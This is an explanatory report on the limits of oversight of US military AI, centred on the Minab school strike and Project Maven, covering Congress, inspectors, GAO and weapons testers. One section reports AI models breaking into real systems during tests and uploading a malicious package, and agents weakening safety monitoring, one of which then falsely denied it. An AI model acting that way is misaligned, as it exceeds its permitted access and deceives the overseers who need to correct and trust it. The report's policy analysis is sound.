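Most of the people whose job was to do that checking were gone before the war began. In 2022 the Pentagon launched a program to reduce civilian casualties, with plans to map where civilians were before an attack and analyze the risks to them. The Trump administration ended it in 2025, according to Allam's *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (2026). In July 2026 the Office of Senator John Hickenlooper said that Hegseth had cut civilian-harm staff at the military's combatant commands, which include CENTCOM, by more than 90 percent. That month other lawmakers said in *Crow, Warren Demand Answers on Dismantling of Civilian Protections by Defense Department* (Office of Congressman Jason Crow, 2026) that a report by the Pentagon's inspector general had found every objective of the program's action plan "at risk," and that the department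 might have broken federal law by defunding the work.

Bloomberg's sources said that civilian-harm specialists never assessed the school before the strike, which Bloomberg linked to the staff cuts. Current and former officials told Allam that the program would almost certainly have reduced civilian deaths over the previous year. Some of them had worked on it, and their claim can't be tested. The argument is fairly strong for Minab, though, because the school had a website and a wall, and a specialist looking for civilians near the base would have had a good chance of finding it.

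The cuts affect record-keeping as well as strikes. The program also covered the response after civilians had died, so with fewer staff, the military will probably document fewer failures. If recorded cases then fall, outsiders won't know whether targeting has improved or fewer people are looking for failures.

### Accounts that leave out the software

In October 2019, American special forces raided the Syrian compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State. About 300 meters away, Maven's image recognition detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two farm workers on their way home from an olive press. A third man, Barakat, lost an arm. The military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) recounts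 that Maven's role became public only years later. Until then, the dispute appeared to be only about whether the men were civilians, and people following it had no reason to ask why the commander was looking at that vehicle.

The military has sometimes been more open about automation. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defense batteries shot down a British Tornado and a U.S. Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Patriot's software used fixed rules, not machine learning, to decide from radar tracks whether an object was a threat, and the system could then fire with little human involvement. The Defense Science Board, a committee of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the system's performance and published a short unclassified summary in January 2005.

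The board disclosed three main problems. The equipment for recognizing friendly aircraft worked badly. Patriot batteries did not share a good enough picture of the air traffic. The batteries also ran largely automatically, and operators were trained to trust the software. This suits a heavy missile attack but not a sky full of friendly aircraft. The board recommended giving operators more control and changing the software, displays and training to allow it.

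The summary does not include a step-by-step account of each loss. A British military inquiry, which the Ministry of Defence had published in 2004, provided one for the Tornado. It found that the Patriot's software had classified the plane as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, because its rules for recognizing such missiles were too broad. The Patriot crew, who had trained to react quickly and trust the system, fired. The American summary mentions the operators' excessive trust in the software but not this classification error.

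The American summary appeared 21 months after the last of the losses, so a nine-month wait for the Minab findings is not extraordinary in itself. But both governments published something about the software, even though the Patriot was still in service and a detailed account of its classification rules could have helped an enemy. They described the kind of error without giving the thresholds that would have let a pilot imitate a friendly aircraft.

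### Incident reports from AI companies

In 2026 AI companies published far more about their models' failures than the Pentagon did about Maven's. Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July 30 and September 9 in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic's own analysis, explains that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

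Fortune reported that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehavior by its agents by mid-October. ABC News covered two more later that month, in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, and one of them then falsely denied it. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation. Readers of these reports can learn what the model was asked to do, what it did, and how sure the company is about the reason, but nobody outside the government can learn those things about Maven at Minab.

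The comparison is not entirely fair to the military, because the companies own the logs, their incidents killed nobody, and no enemy army is trying to learn how to fool their software on a battlefield. Their reports are also not outside scrutiny, because each company decides what to publish and when. One of OpenAI's agents breached an Australian government health portal in June, and the government did not hear of it until September. Still, some of what the companies published could help attackers or embarrass the companies in court. They could publish it because their systems had recorded each step the models took.

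### What a strike record would need

To establish whether AI contributed to a strike, an investigator would need at least the following:

- Where the target came from: the person or software that first proposed it, and when.
- Every AI tool used between that proposal and the strike, with its version and settings. If planners used none, the record should say so, since a blank field could mean either that they used no AI or that nobody filled it in.
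- The inputs, including the database entries and images that the software drew on and the date of each one. For Minab, this would show whether the analyst's note from 2019 was among them.
- The output as the operator saw it, with any ranking, confidence score or warning.
- What people did next: who reviewed the recommendation, for how long and against which other sources, and who dismissed any warning and why.
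- Whether anyone checked for civilians nearby, and what they found.
- A strike number that also appears in the damage assessment and any civilian-harm assessment. In al-Rawi's case, a shared number could have led CENTCOM from the dead man's file to the Maven log.

Staff could not fill in such a form by hand. In the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets, or about one every minute and a half. But software that produces a ranked list in minutes can save the list, the inputs and the time of each click. Reviewers would only have to add their reasons and anything they consulted outside the system.

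One strike record still cannot show what would have happened without the software. If the military also keeps the old version of the model and its inputs, investigators can run it again with the school correctly labeled. If Maven no longer recommends the site, the original recommendation depended on the outdated entry. If it still does, the software has a separate fault. To judge whether officers relied on the software too much, investigators would also need the recommendations that officers rejected, because an officer who approved 99 of 100 targets in an hour was probably not checking them closely.

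Most of this record would stay classified, but a few fields could be public. For Minab, the Pentagon could state whether Maven recommended the site, the year of the newest image planners used, and whether anyone saw a warning that the intelligence was old.

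## What can Congress find out, and what stops it?

Congress pays for military AI and can withhold money until the Pentagon answers its questions, which gives it more power than any other outsider. Yet when more than a hundred House members asked whether Maven had identified the school in Minab as a target, they did not get an answer. How much members can learn depends on their committee assignments and on what the executive branch chooses to report.

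### Which committees oversee military AI

In each chamber, the Armed Services Committee writes that chamber's version of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets military policy. The Appropriations Committee decides how much the military may spend, and an intelligence committee oversees the spy agencies.

Military AI programs often fall under the jurisdiction of more than one committee. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which adopted Project Maven, is both an intelligence agency and part of the Defense Department, so the armed services and intelligence committees each have a claim to oversee it. The armed services committees have the main responsibility for overseeing the combatant commands, whose officers use Maven to choose targets.

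Defense and intelligence legislation also overlaps. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes a section of the act that requires standards for testing AI in the intelligence agencies, including its performance, safety and lawfulness. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* would fund the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies through a single bill of nearly $1.1 trillion.

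When committees' oversight overlaps, one may notice what another has missed. However, the Pentagon's required reports on autonomous weapons go only to the armed services and appropriations committees, known together as the congressional defense committees.

### Reports on special access programs

Congress wrote its main reporting rules for special access programs in 1987. They are in section 119 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, which requires the Secretary of Defense to report to the defense committees every March. For each program in the budget, the report must include a brief description of the program and its milestones, its costs so far, and its expected costs for the next several years. A February report must justify each new program and identify existing programs with similar technology or a similar mission. The Secretary must normally give 14 days' notice before declassifying information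 about a program, and may not start a program until 30 days after notifying the committees.

The reports Congress receives on special access programs are mostly budget documents. If a model that looks for missile launchers were a special access program, the committees would learn what it cost and when its next milestone was due. If the model mistook 8 percent of ordinary trucks for launchers, the law would not require the Secretary of Defense to tell them, so a member would have to think to ask about its error rate.

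Even the annual budget reports may have stopped, because the duty to submit them ended on December 31, 2021, under a law passed in 2016, according to a note in the Code. Unless Congress has since revived that duty, the committees have a legal right to the notices but must request the yearly figures.

A program is waived when the Secretary judges that reporting information about it would harm national security. The Secretary then gives that information, with the reason for the waiver, only to the chair and senior minority member of each defense committee. The law lists the appropriations subcommittee on defense separately, which makes three bodies in each chamber, so at most 12 of the 535 members of Congress receive the information.

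The waiver power covers the reports but not the 30-day notice, so as the law is written, the full committees should still hear about a waived program before it starts. But the law does not say what the notice must contain, so a name and a vague description might be enough.

### What members may do with a secret

Section 119 does not say what members may do with the information. Each chamber has its own secrecy rules and can punish a member who breaks them, including by expulsion. The Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in congressional proceedings. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel used this protection to read aloud from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee meeting. The protection would not cover a member who gave the same pages to a reporter.

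A member of Congress who learns of a high false-alarm rate can question officials in a closed session or try to cut the program's budget, but cannot show the figure to a university expert or use it to explain a vote to constituents. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden warned the Senate that Americans would be stunned and angry to learn how the government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act, a surveillance law, but he could not say what the interpretation was. Two years later, a leak revealed that the government was collecting Americans' telephone records in bulk.

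### Aides, reading rooms and classified annexes

Members of Congress rely on aides to read long documents and prepare questions, but few aides are allowed to see anything about special access programs. Members usually have to read highly classified documents in a secure room and leave any notes there, so they must rely on memory when they question an official weeks later.

Leaders who receive restricted briefings can be even more isolated. In 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, then the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, was briefed on a secret surveillance program. In a handwritten letter to Vice President Cheney, Rockefeller said he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not evaluate the program without consulting staff or counsel. A committee chair briefed on a waived targeting model could have the same problem. An official might truthfully say that the model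 was 95 percent accurate, and the chair might not know to ask whether the test pictures came from the same flights as the training pictures.

Congress used to have more technical help. Its Office of Technology Assessment employed scientists and engineers to advise members, but Congress stopped funding it in 1995. Auditors at the Government Accountability Office now do some of this work.

A classified annex can keep the congressional staff who hear about a problem from recognizing it. Suppose a soldier writes to a member of Congress about a drone that keeps choosing the wrong targets in trials. The aide who opens the letter has read the public part of a Pentagon report, which says only that two systems are under review. The classified annex names the drone, but the aide cannot read it, and the few committee staff who can may never see the letter.

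Committees can subpoena documents, but usually only if the majority party agrees, and that party may not want to embarrass its own president. Committees can also withhold money. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year of public disputes between Congress and the Pentagon, and notes that the Senate's defense bill would restrict officials' travel until they meet set objectives. *Senate Bill 4784* (Bill Sponsor, 2026) would limit the Air Force Secretary's travel funds until a briefing on a project at Lincoln Laboratory. Such threats can help a committee obtain a document it knows about, but they are less useful for discovering a problem that nobody has mentioned.

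### Three reporting duties for autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, is public and was last updated in 2023. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), three senior officials must approve a covered weapon before formal development begins, and a slightly different group of three must approve it again before the military fields it. The Deputy Secretary of Defense may waive this review in cases of "urgent military need." DefenseScoop's *Congress to require rundown from DOD on approvals and deployments* reported in late 2024 that officials would say little in public about which weapons had gone through the review. Congress has imposed a reporting requirement connected to the directive in each defense act from fiscal 2024 to fiscal 2026.

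Section 251 of the 2024 act requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the defense committees within 30 days of any change to the directive. The notice must describe the change and give the reasons for it. Since the directive is public, the reasons are likely to be the most useful part of the notice.

Section 1066 of the 2025 act requires a yearly report on lethal autonomous weapons, with the first due by December 31, 2025 and the last by the end of 2029. The text in AGORA's *Reports on approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapon systems*, part of a database of AI laws, calls for four lists:

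- weapons that senior officials have approved, with the dates
- weapons excused from the senior review, with the dates
- weapons now under review
- weapons that failed to win approval

The law describes this as a report on "approval and deployment," but it doesn't require any of the lists to include where the military has used a weapon or how well it worked. The main report must be unclassified, and the Secretary may add a classified annex.

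Section 1061 of the 2026 act, which created section 130g of Title 10, requires written notice to Congress within 30 days of any waiver under the directive. According to AGORA's *Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, the notice must include the reason for the waiver, a description of the weapon or technology, and the waiver's expected duration. It too must be unclassified, with a classified annex if the Secretary thinks it necessary. The same section also added legal reviews to the lists in the yearly report. Congress no longer has to wait for that report to learn of a waiver, but the military may already have used the weapon by the time the notice arrives.

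None of these reports or notices appears to be public. The laws require delivery to committees but not publication, so even an unclassified report can stay inside the government. In March 2026, almost three months after the first yearly report was due, the Congressional Research Service wrote that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States had developed lethal autonomous weapons or was developing them. The Pentagon had therefore probably not published a list of approved weapons by then.

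### Why Maven falls outside these duties

Directive 3000.09 does not apply to decision-support systems such as Maven because they are not weapons. Maven only recommends targets for a separate weapon to attack.

The Minab strike shows how large this gap is. Suppose Maven recommended the school as a target, an officer approved it, and a guided missile flew to the coordinates. The directive would treat the missile as semi-autonomous at most, because a human selected its target, so a complete and honest yearly report would not mention the missile or Maven. The law did not require a report to Congress on how Maven performed in any strike of the war with Iran.

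Autonomous weapons can reasonably be treated differently from software that makes recommendations, because a person can reject a recommendation but may be unable to stop a weapon in time. This reason is weaker when officers have only minutes to review a long list of recommendations. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* that conventional planning involves many people with different expertise, who check one another. If software replaces much of that process, one person's approval at the end is a poor substitute for those checks.

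The Pentagon's use of software subscriptions may create another gap in what Congress knows. Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* criticizes lawmakers for addressing subscriptions in missile defense but not in targeting and surveillance systems such as Maven. A supplier can update subscription software many times a year, so Congress would learn little about the version in use from a report on whether officials approved the system.

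### Reports drafted by AI

The Pentagon has begun using AI to write some of the reports that Congress requires. The department's technology chief, Emil Michael, said at an event in 2026 that staff could load the relevant papers into a model and get a draft in 5 hours instead of 200. The number of required reports rose from 500 in 2000 to about 1,400 in 2020, according to Government Accountability Office figures cited in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* (Rogelberg, 2026). If all 1,400 took 200 hours each, they would occupy about 140 full-time staff, compared with three or four at 5 hours each.

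This should make it harder for the Pentagon to argue that another report would be too much work. Another official, Jacob Glassman, said that a short-staffed team had used AI to produce its best report in five years. He did not say which report, and outsiders have no independent measure of its quality.

A model drafting a report can summarize only the documents that officials give it. If they leave out a failed test, the draft will probably omit it too, and the prose may be so smooth that nobody notices. A human author could also miss the test, but an engineer who spends weeks on a report has more chances to come across it. Congress could require each report to list the documents behind it. Committee staff could then ask for the originals, or for any document they know is missing from the list.

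### The proposals of 2026

Several bills would close some of these gaps, and the House defense bill would do the most for decision-support systems. Section 1513 of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a subcommittee text from May, would require the Pentagon to set rules for AI that recommends or materially influences decisions about the use of force. The rules would cover approval, testing, human involvement and auditing. Clark called this a "big change."

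If the Pentagon put those rules into Directive 3000.09, existing laws would require it to notify Congress of the revision and any later waivers. Maven would still not appear in the yearly lists, which cover only lethal autonomous weapons, unless Congress also amended section 1066.

Section 1501 of the same text would create a central program for reporting AI incidents, including cases that could have caused serious harm but did not. It would also require that officials be able to get the relevant logs promptly. From 2027 to 2031, the defense committees would receive a yearly report giving the number of incidents and vulnerabilities, the main trends and the corrective action taken. The report would be unclassified, with an optional annex.

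How much Congress learned would depend on what officials counted as an incident. One part of the definition covers an event in which an AI system "causes" unintended harm. After a strike like the one on Minab, officials could argue that an outdated database caused the deaths and the software worked as designed. Even if they counted the strike, the yearly report might include it only in a total.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's bill would create a similar incident repository and require systems to keep records of "target selection data and logic," according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). After Minab, investigators had no public assurance that Maven kept such records. The bill would also write the directive's review process into law and forbid AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. It would not ban AI from nuclear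 targeting, and it directs the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the bill would also ban using these systems to monitor or profile people in the United States.

In October, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed a separate bill aimed at the companies. It would apply to contractors with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more, subject to other conditions (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). They would have to tell the Pentagon who has access to their models' internal parameters, and whether a model has evaded safeguards or taken unrequested autonomous actions. They would also have to report serious security incidents within 72 hours and significant flaws or worrying behavior within seven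 days, and confirm at least every 90 days that their information is still accurate.

The Banks–Gillibrand bill would give the Pentagon facts that it may now lack. The companies would report to the Pentagon, so members of Congress would depend on officials to pass the information on. Because the bill concentrates on the security and behavior of the models, it would not necessarily reveal that officers had trusted a model too much.

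None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO) reported in September that the House had passed its defense bill in July by 216 votes to 212, and that the Senate had failed, in a 50–46 vote, to bring its own version to the floor. Negotiators could still combine the House bill with the Senate committee's text. As late as mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared those two texts. The Washington Sun reported on December 3 that lawmakers were weighing additions to the bill.

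The House Intelligence Committee approved its own intelligence authorization bill for fiscal 2027 on July 20. *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT* (Vance, 2026) says the bill combines more investment in AI with broader oversight powers. The intelligence provisions for fiscal 2026 became law as part of the defense act, so whether this bill becomes law may also depend on the defense negotiations.

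### Does closed-door oversight work?

Supporters of closed sessions argue that officials will discuss a weapon's flaws only if they trust the people in the room. A general can tell a closed committee which netting hides a launcher, but cannot reveal that on television. Without an audience, members also have less reason to make speeches and may find it easier to compromise.

The Senate's AI rules offer some support for this view. Exchange Monitor's *SASC advances fiscal 2027 NDAA summary with SLCM-N language* reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee worked on its bill in closed session. Its Republican majority accepted AI provisions based largely on a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, according to the Arms Control Association. But the House committee, which debates its bill in public, also produced rules for AI incidents, so secrecy was probably not essential.

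Critics argue that closed oversight leads members of Congress to side with the agencies they oversee, because members depend on those agencies for access and hear mostly their side. A leader who was told about a program early and stayed silent also shares some of the blame if it fails, and so has a reason to defend it. The work brings little political reward, since a senator who spends a month studying Maven's error rates cannot tell voters what that work achieved.

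The Senate Intelligence Committee's investigation of the CIA's interrogation program shows that closed oversight can be tough on an agency. Committee staff went through more than six million pages of CIA records and concluded that the agency had repeatedly given Congress inaccurate information. But the investigation began after the program had ended, and CIA employees improperly searched computers that the committee's staff were using. The committee published a redacted summary of about 500 pages in 2014, more than five years after the investigation began, and the full report is still secret.

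That investigation succeeded because the staff could read original records and the committee insisted on publishing its conclusions. The reporting duties for autonomous weapons provide for neither access to original records nor publication. The committees receive lists and explanations prepared by the Pentagon, without the underlying test results or logs. Critics are therefore right about these duties, even if closed sessions can work elsewhere. The committees could tell the public more without declassifying anything, by publishing the unclassified part of each yearly report. The public does not know how many autonomous weapons the Pentagon has approved, or whether the first report arrived.

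## What can inspectors, auditors and weapons testers see?

Members of Congress learn about military AI mostly from papers that the Pentagon writes. But three offices can send people with security clearances to read the records and question staff: the Defense Department's inspector general, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), and the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), whose office checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions. GAO is more independent than the other two because it works for Congress, while the inspector general and the testing director are Pentagon officials whom the President can dismiss.

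### The inspector general and the Secretary's veto

The Department of War's Office of Inspector General looks for waste, fraud and failing programs throughout the Defense Department, which has used "Department of War" as a secondary name since September 2025. The law gives the office access to whatever staff and materials it considers necessary, as it reminded officials in its *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026). The office can subpoena witnesses from a contractor such as Palantir, but it must use other means to question federal employees.

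Most agency heads cannot stop an inspector general's inquiry, but the Secretary of Defense sometimes can. The U.S. Code's *Additional provisions with respect to the Inspector General* puts the office under the Secretary's control whenever an audit or investigation needs information on any of these subjects:

- sensitive operational plans
- intelligence matters
- counterintelligence matters
- criminal investigations by other parts of the department that relate to national security
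- anything else whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security

The Secretary may then forbid the office from starting or finishing the inquiry, seeing the information or issuing a subpoena, if the Secretary judges this necessary to protect national security. A study of how Maven ranked targets in Iran would need operational plans and intelligence, so Hegseth would have legal grounds to stop it.

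If the Secretary uses this power, the inspector general must notify several congressional committees within 30 days, and the Secretary then has another 30 days to send them the reasons. Congress could wait two months for an explanation, and the law does not require anyone to publish it. The notice is still a deterrent, because blocking an inquiry into a failed strike would draw the committees' attention to that strike. But an inspector general who expects a veto might choose a safer subject, in which case Congress would receive no notice.

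The inspector general's job is also less secure than the law suggests. On January 24, 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Defense Department's, Robert Storch. The law requires the President to give Congress 30 days' notice and specific reasons for each dismissal, and Trump did not do so. In September 2025, a federal judge ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors who had sued, because Trump could have given notice and dismissed them again.

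The Pentagon inspector general's office continued to criticize its superiors after the dismissals. In December 2025, under an acting head, it published a report faulting Hegseth for sending details of a planned strike over the messaging app Signal. The dismissals may still influence which inquiries future inspectors general open, but outsiders would have trouble detecting that.

### What the inspectors found about AI

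In June 2026 the Department of War Office of Inspector General (OIG) began checking what had become of its earlier recommendations on AI. It listed five reports. The two about AI inside intelligence agencies are classified, so the public cannot read them. One, from 2023, covers the defense intelligence agencies' use of human language technology, software that processes speech and text. The other, dated February 10, 2026, covers the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's integration of Maven. Of the remaining three, one is about how the Pentagon manages AI and two are mainly about quantum technologies.

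The public listing for the Department of War OIG's *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's Integration of Maven* shows that inspectors made one recommendation, which remains open. In place of the recommendation's text, the listing says "Report is Classified." The report is dated 18 days before the Minab strike. It examined one agency's adoption of the software, so it may not have dealt with choosing targets at all. The public cannot tell whether inspectors had considered the problem of outdated intelligence, let alone warned about it.

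Even the subject of some inquiries is secret. In June 2026 the Department of War OIG (2026) announced an "Evaluation of a Classified Program" and said the evaluation's objective was classified, so outsiders could not tell whether it involved AI.

The reports the public can read deal with management. In November 2024, DoD OIG published a redacted report on the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which leads the Pentagon's AI policy. The documents setting out the office's powers and the department's AI policy were still drafts that June, and inspectors concluded that other parts of the department were unclear about the office's responsibilities. An earlier report on Project Maven, which MeriTalk summarized, found that officials had monitored four contracts and a cooperative agreement properly but had not documented how they did it. Neither finding shows how often Maven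 makes errors such as mistaking a truck for a launcher.

### GAO and the intelligence agencies

GAO's independence is better protected. The President cannot dismiss its head, the comptroller general, who serves a single 15-year term. Federal law entitles GAO to agency records, and the comptroller general can sue an agency that refuses to hand them over.

GAO's right to records is weakest for intelligence. The comptroller general cannot sue over records of activities the President has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. In 1988 the Justice Department advised that GAO had no right to intelligence records at all, because Congress had given that oversight to its intelligence committees. GAO has long disagreed, and for decades the CIA largely refused to cooperate with its audits. In 2010 Congress ordered the Director of National Intelligence to write rules on GAO's access.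 The resulting 2011 directive tells agencies to cooperate in general, but normally keeps GAO from reviewing "core" activities, including intelligence collection, analysis and funding.

Maven is used for both military operations and intelligence analysis. GAO can argue that it is auditing a military operation when a combatant command uses Maven to draw up a target list. But if the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency uses Maven to find objects in satellite pictures, the agency can call this intelligence analysis and cite the directive. Auditors tracing a mistaken strike might therefore see the target list but not the image or database entry on which it was based.

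The Pentagon can also keep parts of GAO's reports from the public. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022) is the public version of a restricted report and omits information the department considered sensitive. It disclosed that the Pentagon's first inventory of its AI projects left out classified ones. Civilian agencies must report inventories of their AI uses, but GAO notes that the Defense Department is exempt.

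In July 2026 the Pentagon marked an entire GAO report on the F-35 fighter as controlled unclassified information, according to POGO's *The Bunker* (2026). Lawmakers could see the report, but GAO could publish only the title. A GAO official said this had not happened to any of its acquisition reviews in two decades of yearly F-35 reports. The report was not about AI, but the Pentagon could apply the same label to an audit of Maven without having to show that any of it was secret.

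### Three of ten posts

GAO publicly released its most recent report on military AI, *Artificial Intelligence*, on October 14, 2026. The report examines "Responsible AI," the Pentagon's name for its efforts to make AI systems safe and trustworthy. Officials told the auditors in February that the department had 378 uses of AI.

Drawing on GAO's findings, Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the division in charge of Responsible AI had filled only three of its ten authorized posts as of February 2026. By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan were still unfinished. A working council meant to coordinate the effort did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials told GAO that other work had got in the way, including guidance on generative AI.

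Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) relays GAO's finding that, during the months-long gap, officials from four parts of the department ran into problems that the council could have helped with. It also reports that the Pentagon accepted both of GAO's recommendations, to fix the staffing and to define the council's role.

The Pentagon's safety staff includes more than three people, because the military services and defense agencies appoint their own Responsible AI leads. But GAO found in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that the department could not fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce, so nobody can say with confidence how many people do this work.

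The office also lost rank in August 2025, when its chief stopped reporting directly to the Deputy Secretary of Defense and began reporting to the under secretary for research and engineering. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) calls this "an effective demotion," though supporters say it will bring AI research closer to the battlefield. The change has also delayed a basic reform. GAO asked the Pentagon in 2022 to define who does what on AI, and officials now expect to finish in April 2027.

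The meaning of Responsible AI has also changed. According to GAO, under the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy it includes using models free of developers' usage policies that might limit lawful military uses. A fully staffed division would therefore not necessarily press for more restraint. It could still test systems and monitor their performance, which GAO lists among the division's tasks.

### Why operational tests matter for AI

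Congress created DOT&E in 1983, after scandals over weapons that failed in combat, such as the M16 rifle, which jammed in Vietnam. The director has a legal right to any department records the job requires, approves the operational test plans for major weapons, and must report on the results before full production begins.

In an operational test, ordinary troops use the system under conditions close to those of war. This is especially useful for AI. In the truck example, a laboratory test can establish that the model flags 8 percent of ordinary trucks as launchers, while an operational test can show whether a tired operator, with 80 false alarms on the screen and two minutes to decide, rejects them. It can also show whether crews have learned to trust the software too much, as the Defense Science Board found with the Patriot.

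In December 2024 the office issued a manual on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The office seems to have published more about how to test AI than about the results of such tests.

The law does not guarantee that the Pentagon's operational testing office will test every important system. The office's firmest duties concern major acquisition programs, which by legal definition exclude highly sensitive classified programs. Those duties also do not cover the "middle tier," a faster route that lets the military prototype and field equipment without many of the usual steps. In fiscal 2024 Congress gave the office $10.6 million to oversee more middle-tier programs. As of February 2026 it was overseeing 15 of about 110, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. The office's staff warned GAO that the services might use the faster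 route to avoid operational tests.

The military services may still test the other 95 or so efforts themselves. Dan Grazier of the Stimson Center, a think tank, pointed out in Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?* that military testers ultimately answer to the service that wants the weapon.

### The 2025 cuts

On May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered the testing office to shrink from 126 authorized civilian posts to 30. Only 106 of those posts were filled at the time, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Hegseth said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work, and estimated savings of $300 million a year. In a later speech about the Pentagon's wider purchasing reforms, he said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational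 risk."

This argument has some merit, since people may die if paperwork delays a working drone-detection system by a year. But Responsible Statecraft reports that independent assessments have not found that the office's testing causes undue delay or expense. As of May 2026, the Pentagon had failed to deliver a report Congress had requested on how the cuts affected testing.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows a partial recovery, to 45 posts by January 2026. The office's list of programs to oversee had fallen from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025. Even with the shorter list, the number of programs per authorized post rose from about two before the cuts to nearly four afterwards. Some programs left the list for ordinary reasons, such as cancellation or the end of testing, and others because the office decided it no longer needed to oversee them.

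The loss of expertise was greater than the numbers suggest. Staff told GAO that they now covered kinds of warfare they did not know well, and GAO found gaps in electronic warfare expertise in particular. The reorganization also abolished the directorate that handled emerging technologies. It ended contractor support from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research center that stores the department's test data, and staff could not access those data for about two months. In a letter drawing on GAO's findings, the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) noted that staff also lost access to secure rooms, which made classified programs harder to oversee.

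GAO found a higher risk of undocumented shortfalls, which are hard to count, but did not report a case in which a faulty system had reached troops because of the cuts. It had already criticized the Pentagon's testing policies in December 2025 and made 13 recommendations, including that programs involve testers early and test repeatedly during development. According to GAO, the department agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. Warren wrote in an August 2026 letter that the department had not yet addressed any of them. Repeated testing is important for AI because a supplier can change a model after its only operational test.

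### The removal of 25 years of test reports

On July 30, 2026, the testing office removed the links to 25 years of its unclassified annual reports. Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports* (a summary of Bloomberg's reporting) says that the director, Amy Henninger, ordered the removal. The Pentagon moved the reports to a network that requires a military access card. It justified this with the mosaic argument, saying that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered facts in the reports into detailed profiles of American weaknesses.

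Critics reply that the removal breaks the law. One statute requires the director to give Congress a version of each annual report that is unclassified and free of other restrictions on sharing. That statute alone creates a duty to Congress, not to the public, so POGO also cites a second one, which requires the Pentagon to make reports to Congress publicly available. Grazier went further and said that hiding the information was "proof positive" that the weapons were bad, which doesn't follow because good weapons also have weaknesses worth hiding.

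The Pentagon's argument has some force for new reports, which could reveal current faults, but it is weak for the old ones, which foreign intelligence services had years to download. As of August 17 the files still opened for anyone with the direct address, and POGO has since published links to them. The removal therefore does little to hinder a foreign government, but it makes the reports harder to find for a reporter or a congressional aide without an access card.

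The public reports had already become less informative. Under the Biden administration, the Pentagon gave officials and lawmakers a more detailed version than it gave the public. Defense Daily's *Warren Criticizes Pentagon's Decision To Limit Details In Public Report* describes Warren's criticism of the practice at the time. An official who spoke to Responsible Statecraft did not say whether future reports would be public.

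### Is the main limit secrecy or staffing?

The main barrier for the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, is now staffing. The office does not oversee about 95 rapid-prototyping efforts, so declassification would not give the public a DOT&E assessment of them. The staff shortage may get worse, because the administration has proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds for fiscal 2027, even though the 2026 defense act requires the Pentagon to request enough money for the director's duties.

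Secrecy limits the inspector general's work more than staffing does. Inspectors with clearances have already studied Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, but the public can't read what they found, and hiring more staff would not change that. Intelligence agencies can keep GAO's auditors out, and the Pentagon can restrict what they publish.

Secrecy also makes staff shortages harder to fix. Because of clearance and access rules, a testing office cannot simply borrow a machine-learning expert from a university for a month, and it may need many months to replace a tester who leaves a classified system.

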